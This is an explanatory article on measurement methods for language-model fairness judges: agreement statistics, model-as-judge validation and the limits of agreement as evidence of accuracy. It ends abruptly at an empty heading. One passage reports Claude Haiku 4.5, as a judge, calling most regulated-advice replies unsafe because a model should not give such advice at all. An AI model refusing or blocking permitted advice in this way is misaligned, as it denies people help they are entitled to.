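# Inter-rater agreement as a substitute for ground truth in automated fairness scoring of text

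## What is a fairness score for text, and why does agreement stand in for a correct answer?

A fairness score for text is a number or label that indicates how unequally or harmfully a text, or a set of texts, treats groups of people or viewpoints. Researchers and developers score the output of language models, such as a chatbot's advice or a generated story. They look for slurs, stereotypes, worse answers to some groups than to others, and political or cultural slant. One evaluation can produce tens of thousands of replies, more than a research team can read, so evaluators often use a second language model to do the scoring.

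There is no list of correct scores to check that second model against, so evaluators usually compare its scores with those of other raters, human or model, and report how well they agree. Agreement is evidence that the raters are consistent, but not necessarily that they are right.

### One question, two replies, two scores

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested whether language models give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. They had GPT-4o draft questions, screened the drafts by hand, and ended with 234 neutral questions and 2,106 counterparts, nine for each neutral question, each mentioning a different kind of disability. For example, one neutral question is about the best credit card options, and one of its counterparts is about the best options for people with mental health and behavioural disorders.

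Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered the second question with a list of well-known cards and claimed that each had a mental-health programme. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, then received the question, the answer and a rubric, which is a written set of scoring criteria. The criteria were relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Qwen gave the answer 5 out of 10. Its stated reason was that none of the big card issuers advertises such a programme. The answer to the neutral question got 8.

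Under the rubric, each number rates the quality of an answer, and the fairness score comes from comparing the two. Panda and colleagues counted a pair as degraded when the disability version scored at least 5 per cent below its neutral counterpart, and used the share of degraded pairs as their measure of bias. That share ranged from 23 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini to 57 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Where the judge scores in whole points, as in the printed examples, a fall from 8 to 7 counts as much as a fall from 8 to 5. The share also doesn't account for pairs in which the disability version scored higher, though in t-tests on the same scores the neutral average was higher for all 21 models.

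This is paired scoring, in which two prompts differ only in the group or viewpoint they name and the evaluator compares the replies. The other design scores a text by itself, as when a rater marks a reply as containing a slur or places a piece of advice on a scale from collectivist to individualist. If a judge marks everything a point too low, single scores are wrong but paired differences are still correct, because the error cancels in the subtraction. A judge that is harsher only on replies about disability distorts the paired difference too. AccessEval also gave its judge different instructions for the two sides. The prompt described an expert in general user experience for neutral questions, but an accessibility expert for disability questions, who was to look for disability-specific accommodations as well. That extra requirement could account for some of the three-point gap.

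The credit-card item also helps define some terms. A *rater* is any person or model that assigns a label or score to a text, such as Qwen2.5-72B or a student who scores the same reply by hand. A *model judge* is a language model instructed to rate text, usually another model's output, so Qwen2.5-72B is also a model judge. *Ground truth* is the correct label for an item, known from a source other than the ratings being checked. For the claim about a card's mental-health programme, the bank's own terms would provide it. A *construct* is the property a score is meant to measure, such as "reinforces a harmful stereotype" or, in AccessEval, bias against disabled people.

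*Reliability* is how consistent ratings are across raters or repetitions. *Validity* is how well ratings capture the construct. A bathroom scale that shows 72 kilograms every time the same person steps on it is reliable, but if the person weighs 68 kilograms, its readings are wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the more extreme example of a thermometer fixed at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but measures nothing. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged and must change it when an edit alters the construct. They write that earlier checks on model judges covered the first requirement and neglected the second.

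### Why there is no answer key

An evaluator judging the credit cards can look up whether the bank runs the programme, but not whether that fact warrants a score of 5 or whether a gap of three points counts as "unfair".

One reason agreement stands in for a correct answer is that people can mean different things by fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call it essentially contested, meaning that it has several understandings, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. One reader of the credit-card replies may want both replies to be equally accurate and detailed. Another may want everybody to get the same list of cards, and may find the idea of a special card for people with a mental illness patronising. These two readers can study the same text with equal care and score it differently. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debates over rival fairness formulas are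 often disagreements about values, which the mathematics makes harder for outsiders to follow.

Harm also depends on where a text appears. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, note that content suitable for a retail platform may be inappropriate in a children's classroom. In their example, a chatbot that produces offensive text 1 per cent of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but unfit for mental-health support. A rater who sees only the text has to guess the setting, and two raters may guess differently.

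An expert's label is still a rating, though from a better-informed rater, so it cannot stand in for the missing correct answer. When the human annotators in AccessEval diverged widely on a reply, a senior adjudicator set the final score, which settled the disagreement without showing who had been right. Experts disagree even on much simpler questions. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had language-technology researchers judge whether papers dealt with text generation, with two researchers judging each paper. The two agreed on 82 per cent of the papers.

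### The chain of substitution

Without a key, evaluators put something in its place, and then often put something cheaper in place of that.

A human panel first reads the texts, and its labels stand in for the truth. This assumes that the property is visible in the text, that the panel can see it, and that the panel understands the criteria as the evaluator meant them. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) doubt the last assumption, citing a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation that found vague or missing definitions of criteria and instructions without examples or clear scales. Panels that worked from such instructions may have rated something other than what the evaluator intended, in which case an automated judge that matches their labels makes the same mistake.

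The panel's scores are then combined into one value per item, either the majority label or the mean. If three annotators score a reply 7, 7 and 4, the mean is 6, which none of them gave. The mean is the right summary if the raters' differences are random errors around one correct value. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler average out to a person's true height, but self-reported heights on dating websites average too high because both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Collecting more of these reports makes the average steadier but doesn't remove the overstatement. Averaging also assumes that a correct value exists. If the 4 came from the only annotator who had the disability in question, it may have been the best-informed score of the three.

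Next, a model judge replaces the panel because it agreed with the panel on a sample. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, two of the researchers labelled 150 replies by hand. The judge agreed with each of them almost as well as they agreed with each other, and the paper concludes that the quality of the judge is "not a significant source of error". That conclusion follows only if the two researchers were right and the judge does as well on the replies that nobody labelled.

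A judge can also look more dependable than a person without rating any better, if the two are compared with different things. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot replies, reports that its judge agreed with the human scores better than the human annotators agreed with one another. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the judge's scores were compared with an average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual noise, while each annotator's scores were compared with those of one other annotator.

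The choice of people matters even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) An evaluator would have found the judge usable or rejected it depending on which panel's ratings they had.

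At the end of the chain, two or more model judges rate the texts, and their agreement with one another replaces comparison with a human panel. This assumes that the models would not make the same mistakes, so they would agree only when they were right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, gives some reason for doubt. Three model judges and three people rated how comprehensive a set of legal analyses was. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, the models reached 0.41 and the people 0.09. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper attributes the models' consistency to a pattern that they share. The weak correlations don't prove that the models were wrong, because the average of three people who agree this little is mostly noise,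 and even a faultless judge would match it poorly. But the study does show that models can agree with one another in a way that people's ratings do little to explain.

### Two studies that argue from agreement

AccessEval replaces the panel with a model as judge. Three annotators scored 1,200 replies using the same instructions as the judge, and Panda and colleagues took the mean as the human score. The annotators agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.82. The researchers then tried three models as judges. The rank correlation with the human scores, which compares the order in which two raters place the items, was 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for DeepSeek. Panda and colleagues read these values, all above 0.75, as "confirming their reliability", and they present the judge as a scalable alternative to human annotation for evaluating bias. They add in their limitations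 that the judge may carry subtle biases from its training data.

These high correlations support the claim that the judge can reproduce this panel's scores, but the evidence has limits. The 1,200 replies came from two small models, and the judge went on to score 21 models. The p-value reported with the 0.86 correlation is 0.008, far larger than 1,200 separate replies would give, so the correlation probably rests on many fewer points, perhaps on averages, which tend to correlate more strongly than single scores. The annotators, like the judge, also rated the quality of answers, and nobody rated whether a gap in quality amounted to bias. AccessEval ran two other measures, one of emotional tone and one of how favourably a text portrays people, and neither correlated with the judge's results. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that bias has several separate forms, but the results would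 look the same if one of the measures were picking up something other than bias.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), the other study, asked whether chatbots give individualist advice to people from collectivist societies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received ten personal dilemmas, such as a family's pressure to accept an arranged marriage, in versions for users from ten countries. Two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each of the 840 replies on its own, from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a figure for the values of the user's country from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of the user's country.

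No human rated any reply. The support for the scores is the correlation between the two judges, r = 0.575, which according to the paper "confirms convergent validity". In measurement theory, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, that term has a narrower meaning: a new measure correlates with an existing measure of the same construct that has already been shown to be valid. Neither judge had been validated in this way, so the correlation is closer to a measure of reliability. It is also moderate, since r squared is about 0.33, meaning that the two sets of scores share about a third of their variation. Nor does a correlation detect an error that shifts every score by the same amount. If both judges scored every reply one point too individualist, r would still be 0.575, but the true gap would be 0.24 points in the collectivist direction. The survey cannot rule this out, because it records what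 people in a country value and contains no correct score for a chatbot's reply. Jeripity Venkata writes that the judges' training may have given them the same individualist bias as the models under test.

The audit also relies on agreement to support its matching of dilemmas to survey questions. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a question by hand, then had GPT-4o choose independently. They agreed on seven of the ten, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the matches are not idiosyncratic.

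Cost and scale explain much of the appeal of using a model as the judge. AccessEval puts 2,340 questions to 21 models, which produces 49,140 replies. Having three people read each reply would take about 147,000 readings, and the human panel did 3,600. Panda and colleagues cite the expense of human annotation as a reason to use a model judge. To save money, they also chose Qwen2.5-72B over GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had agreed slightly better with the annotators. For the cultural audit, a human panel would have required raters in ten countries, and Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, leaves native-speaker raters to future work.

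The practice is now common well beyond fairness. Among 3,334 papers on text generation, Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of those from before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46 per cent did, more than the 43 per cent that used human evaluation. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a model judge against people.

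## What do agreement statistics measure, and what can they hide?

An agreement statistic summarises how closely two or more sets of ratings match. AccessEval reported Krippendorff's alpha for its annotators and rank correlations for its judges, while the audit of cultural advice reported an ordinary correlation. All of these have a maximum of 1, but they measure different things, so the same ratings can score 1 on one measure and below 0 on another.

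### The formulas

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so percent agreement is 70%. Some matches would occur even if both people labelled at random. Random raters match on half of the items with two equally common labels, on a third with three, and on far more when one label dominates. The same 70% therefore means different things on different tasks.

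*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (O − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. E comes from each rater's label frequencies. In the example, one rater calls 30 per cent of the utterances statements and the other 40 per cent. If they applied their labels without regard to the utterance, both would say "statement" 12 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and "request" 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). E is the sum of these, 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. The calculation only sets the level of agreement at which kappa is zero, and isn't meant to describe how raters really work.

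*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. O becomes the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item. For example, if two of three raters flag a reply, one of the three pairs agrees. E comes from the pooled labels, so if 30 per cent of them are "unfair", E is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58.

Pooling the raters' flagging frequencies changes the agreement score when they flag at different rates. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 replies and one of them flags 60. If the other flags 70, Cohen's kappa is 0.13. If the other flags only 30, kappa is 0.26, because raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance. With pooled frequencies, the two values are 0.12 and 0.19. Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice depends on what "chance" should mean. Cohen's version estimates chance agreement between the two raters who did the work, while the pooled version estimates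 it between arbitrary raters.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

With Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as 1, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss's kappa. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha also works with missing ratings, so not every rater has to read every text. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, also give partial credit for near misses.

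*Correlation* has two common forms, Pearson's r and Spearman's rank correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the order of the scores. Adding a constant to all of one rater's scores changes neither. Suppose one rater gives four replies the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are 1, but percent agreement is 0, Cohen's kappa is −0.23, and alpha with squared differences is 0.71.

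For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the judge's errors alongside its correlations. It also reports kappa for the pass mark, since a judge can rank answers well and still wrongly pass or fail many of them. In fairness scoring, a constant offset in the judge's scores cancels out in a paired comparison but distorts a count of replies above a threshold.

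| Statistic | What a high value means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two raters usually give the same label | How often they would match by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters match more often than their own label frequencies would produce | How far apart two differing scores are, unless weighted |
| Fleiss's kappa | Pairs from a larger panel match more often than the pooled frequencies would produce | Which rater gave which label |
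| Krippendorff's alpha | Raters differ much less than randomly paired ratings would | Which kind of disagreement lowered it |
| Correlation | Raters' scores rise and fall together | A constant offset and, for Pearson's r, a stretched scale |

An offset that all the raters share escapes every statistic in the table, because each of them compares raters only with one another.

### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

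Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of teaching notes, prints this scale beside a later one by Douglas Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good", and describes the table as only a guide. Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for his alpha, advising researchers to rely on data that score at least 0.8 and to discard data below 0.667. An alpha of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and too low to use by Krippendorff's standard. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language researchers, notes that no set of thresholds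 is generally accepted.

Fixed bands also don't account for the design of the task. Suppose two raters each give the correct label 85 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. At that same accuracy, their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two equally common labels and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten.

### When the flagged label is rare

Most replies from a current chatbot contain no slur or open stereotype, so evaluators are often counting something uncommon. Suppose two graders read 1,000 replies and each flags 50 as unfair. Both flag the same 10, each flags 40 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 910. Now suppose they read another 1,000 replies and each flags 500. Both flag the same 460, each flags 40 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 460. The calculations below include Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

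| | Rare flags | Balanced flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 460 |
| Each flags alone | 40 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 910 | 460 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance (for kappa) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on flagged replies | 20% | 92% |
| Agreement on unflagged replies | 96% | 92% |

Agreement on flagged replies is twice the number of replies that both graders flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two graders. In the example with rare flags, that is 20 out of 100, so when one grader flags a reply as unfair, the other agrees one time in five. The 92 per cent overall agreement comes almost entirely from replies that neither grader flagged.

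Researchers have argued for decades over whether the low kappa is a flaw in the statistic. In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Their objection has some merit, because kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. The two raters who are right 85 per cent of the time have a kappa of 0.49 when half the replies are unfair, but only 0.15 when 5 per cent are.

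The statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports his argument that this estimate can take any value from 0 to 1 but should never exceed 0.5. His AC1 keeps the form of kappa's formula but replaces E. With two labels, E becomes 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of flags. For the rare flags, E is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.91. In that paper's data on personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also argues for AC1, using three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials.

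The answer to the critics is that a low kappa is informative when the label is rare. Suppose a judge never flags anything and an evaluator compares it with a grader who flags 50 of the 1,000 replies. They agree on 95 per cent of the replies. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.95, even though the judge finds no unfair replies. The raters who are right 85 per cent of the time also do badly when unfairness is rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies are unfair, each rater flags about 185, and only about 43 of those flags are correct. Kappa falls because a flag from either rater is now weaker evidence that a reply is unfair.

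AC1 measures how stable the whole set of labels is, which may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how often a second rater would change a label. But it is poor evidence for a fairness score that counts flags. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that researchers cannot interpret AC1 on the scale made for kappa.

The critics' objection is stronger for small samples. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two sets of ratings on one criterion matched exactly in 22 of 28 cases (78.6 per cent) and differed by no more than a point in the other six, yet kappa was −0.11. That is too few cases to show whether the raters could tell a good summary from a poor one. Even in the example with 1,000 replies, changing ten labels so that the graders shared 15 flags instead of 10 would raise kappa from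 0.16 to 0.26.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on the positive and negative labels separately, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends checking each category. Doing this settles much of the practical dispute. A reader who has the four counts can calculate any of these statistics and see how many unfair replies the result depends on.

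### Raw and corrected agreement among model judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa, covering about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie, percent agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time.

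Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the correction for chance, but that correction is too small to explain all of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out the pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, Gemini agreed with the experts on about 67 per cent of all pairs, and the correction for chance accounts for only about half of the gap. The 85 per cent figure alone hides both the chance matches and Gemini's trouble with ties.

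On RewardBench, which has two labels and no ties, the average gap was about 10 points. RewardBench also shows that kappa can depend on how the data is laid out. Its standard files always put the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and expected agreement are then equal, and every judge has a kappa of 0, however good it is. After the researchers shuffled the order, the same judges had kappas of 0.62 to 0.90. Kappa would also be 0, and just as meaningless, on a fairness test set in which the human panel flagged nothing.

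A good result on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two judges in the audit of cultural advice, ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six model judges rate whether replies in six languages were safe. Some replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, for instance about hiring. Pairs of judges gave the same rating to 74 to 79 per cent of these, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. Other replies responded to prompts about violence and other overt harms. Pairs gave the same rating to about 90 per cent of these, and alpha was 0.42 to 0.61.

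Rare labels explain part of the contrast. The effect was even stronger when the judges labelled whether a reply was a refusal. For advice and decisions in Telugu, they matched on 99 per cent of the replies, but alpha was only 0.05 because almost none of the replies was a refusal. The near-zero alpha for safety is also partly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these replies unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly passed them. If five judges always agreed and a sixth always dissented, two thirds of all pairs would still match, but alpha would be about −0.2. An evaluator could learn that one judge was applying a different standard only by looking at the judges one by one.

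Vishnubhotla and colleagues accept points from both sides of the dispute over kappa. They report percent agreement because rare labels can lower alpha even when judges usually agree. But they also conclude that high percent agreement with a low alpha reflects a dominant label rather than real reliability.

### Why a judge can seem to beat the people it copies

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, averaging probably explained the judge's apparent lead over the annotators. The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that any two raters' scores correlate at r, and put every rater's scores on a scale with a variance of 1. The covariance between one rater and the sum of k others is then kr, and the variance of that sum is k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between one rater and the mean of the others:

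r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If people correlate with one another at 0.5, one person correlates with the mean of three others at 0.61. A judge that is as good as one more person will also correlate with that mean at 0.61, which looks better than people if it is compared with the 0.5 between individuals. A judge that correlates with each person at only 0.41 would correlate with the mean at about 0.5 and appear to equal them.

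The effect is largest where people agree least. At r = 0.8, averaging three people raises the correlation only to 0.86. At r = 0.2, averaging nine nearly doubles it, to 0.37. Members of fairness panels often disagree, so this comparison can raise an automated judge's score considerably.

The mismatched comparison remains common. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measures kappa between its judge and the combined label of five annotators, then compares it with the ten kappas between pairs of those annotators. The paper describes this as standard practice.

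*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on three published benchmarks for software engineering. In one, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The students' alpha with one another was 0.23. The judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median student rating, so it seemed to do better than a person. When the researchers compared each student's ratings with the median of the other eight, the alpha was 0.40. The formula above, with r = 0.23 and k = 8, also gives 0.40, although it describes correlations and means, not alphas and medians.

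The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant with so few items. But when He and colleagues counted all the items, the original studies' best judges scored below the held-out human on every criterion in all three benchmarks. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The benchmarks concern code, so they don't show how good fairness judges are, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

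He and colleagues found a related illusion on the items that people dispute most. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating for content, while the human raters had an alpha near 0 with one another. To test this lead, the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed. The human led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Selecting items because two people disagree about them guarantees that those two will agree poorly, so anyone who took no part in the selection seems to agree well by comparison.

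The choice of human reference can also raise or lower a judge's percent agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but the majority of experts only 51 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by holding out a person, as He and colleagues did, or by comparing the judge's average agreement with each person to the average agreement between people. On readability, the average alpha was 0.11 for judge–student pairs and 0.18 for pairs of students.

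### A judge's agreement with itself

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three model judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary contradicted its source, alpha across a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, reached the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of the MT-Bench conversations.

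A fairness score from a single run of such a judge includes this noise. Developers can remove most of it by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but that did not make the judges more accurate. On the summary task, single runs of Qwen 3 averaged 79.4 per cent accuracy against the human labels, with both classes weighted equally. Qwen 3 scored 79.2 per cent at temperature zero and 80.6 per cent with a majority vote over three random runs. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two judges.

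At zero temperature, a judge can also repeat the same bias consistently. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.99 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges they tested for consistency. When they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19 per cent of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as consistent across runs and changed its verdict on 12 per cent. Repeated runs could not have revealed this bias because they kept the answers in the same order.

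A more demanding test of consistency changes the wording of a reply but keeps its meaning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated replies into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same label. On the safety of advice and decisions, Command-A's labels matched 99 per cent of the time with an alpha of 0.09, while Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 80 per cent of the time with an alpha of 0.58. GPT-4o-mini gave every reply the same label, so its labels matched 100 per cent of the time and its alpha is undefined. Percent agreement therefore ranks GPT-4o-mini as the most consistent of the three judges, even though it did not distinguish between any of the replies on this criterion.

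The researchers also paraphrased the replies, but the results are harder to interpret. Some paraphrases made the advice more cautious and others made it more assertive, so a changed verdict may reflect a real difference in the advice.

The evaluator's instructions can vary too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewords the safety policy that a judge applies and counts how many verdicts flip. Kappa between the two sets of verdicts is 1 − F / (1 − E), where F is the share that flipped and E is the agreement expected by chance. Some verdicts would flip even if the judge were rerun with the same policy, and these flips also lower kappa, so the study subtracts their rate from F. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least affected by the rewording, although its kappa was only moderate.

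## Can agreement by itself show that raters are right?

Agreement cannot by itself show that raters are right, because raters also agree when they make the same mistake. How strongly agreement indicates accuracy depends on how often their mistakes coincide. The arithmetic below assumes that every reply has one correct label, "fair" or "unfair", even if nobody knows it.

### From agreement to accuracy

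Suppose two raters each label a share p of the replies correctly. Let c be the correlation between their correctness. It is 0 if knowing that one rater is right says nothing about the other, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on the same replies. Then

both right = p² + c·p(1 − p)

both wrong = (1 − p)² + c·p(1 − p)

The raters agree in exactly these two cases, so the sum is their percent agreement:

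agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c)

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the raters agree on 90 per cent of the replies and c is 0, each is right about 95 per cent of the time. If c is 0.75, each is right only about 72 per cent of the time. For 1,000 replies the two cases look like this:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 897 | 674 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 226 |
| Disagree | 100 | 100 |
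| Accuracy of each rater | 95% | 72% |

An evaluator without an answer key knows only that the raters agree on 900 replies and disagree on 100. If the correlation between the raters' errors (c) is 0.8, this 90 per cent agreement is consistent with an accuracy of 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal the accuracy either. If each rater flags half of the replies, Cohen's kappa is 0.8 however accurate the raters are.

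The equation has a second solution, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves it unchanged. With c = 0, two raters who are right 5 per cent of the time agree as often as two who are right 95 per cent of the time. Raters could be right that rarely if both had read the scale backwards.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, applied the equation to criminal trials, using a more general version in which the two accuracies can differ. Researchers had asked the judges in 290 American trials how they would have decided without a jury, and their answers matched the jury's verdict in 77 per cent of cases. An older study of more than 3,500 trials had found 80 per cent. If judge and jury were equally accurate and erred independently, juries would have been right in 87 per cent of trials in the newer study and 89 per cent in the older one.

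Spencer thinks these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same evidence, and a case that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so their correctness can be correlated even if neither influences the other. If c were 0.5, 77 per cent agreement would mean that juries were right 64 per cent of the time. Model judges that read the same reply under the same rubric are in a similar position.

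### What disagreement proves

When two raters give different answers to a yes/no question that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the items, their two error rates therefore add up to at least d. Any item that both get wrong adds to this, so

average error = d/2 + share of items that both get wrong

The share of replies that both raters get wrong can be anything from 0 to 1 − d, where d is the share on which they disagree. Judging by their ratings alone, two raters who disagree on 10 per cent of the replies could have an average error anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, and two who never disagree could have one anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

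If a text has only one right score, disagreement between two raters proves that at least one of them is wrong. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are right without an assumption about their mistakes, since both could make the same one. An evaluator can therefore reject a pair of raters for disagreeing too much, but can't accept them merely because they agree.

Logical rules can expose some of the errors that agreement hides. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used rules such as "an item can belong to only one of these two categories". Classifiers that break such a rule must have made at least one error. The method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. On four data sets, its accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values.

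Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The rate at which this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate at which both models accept a false claim. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify at least 11 per cent without labels.

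A consistency check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. For example, a fairness evaluator could ask two judges whether reply A is more biased than reply B, and then whether B is more biased than A. The judges would pass even if both consistently chose the wrong reply.

### Reliability limits validity but does not supply it

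Classical test theory, developed for psychological and educational tests, splits a numerical score X into two parts, X = T + E. T is the average score the same procedure would give over endless repetitions, and E is random error. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. T is called the "true score", but it can be wrong. If a bathroom scale always shows 72 kilograms for a person who weighs 68, T is 72.

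Let Y be the construct. Random error is unrelated to Y, so X can correlate with Y only through T:

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

One measure of a score's validity is its correlation with the construct it is meant to measure, and this correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In the audit of cultural advice, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.575. If the judges are interchangeable and their errors are unrelated, each judge's reliability is 0.575. Each judge's scores could then correlate with the real individualism of the replies at no more than √0.575, or about 0.76. Averaging the two judges' scores would raise the reliability to 0.73 and the limit to about 0.85.

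These figures are upper limits. The other factor, the correlation between T and Y, can take any value, and repeating the ratings does not reveal it. Mistakes that the judges share even raise the apparent limit, because they make the judges' scores correlate more strongly.

### When agreement is strong evidence

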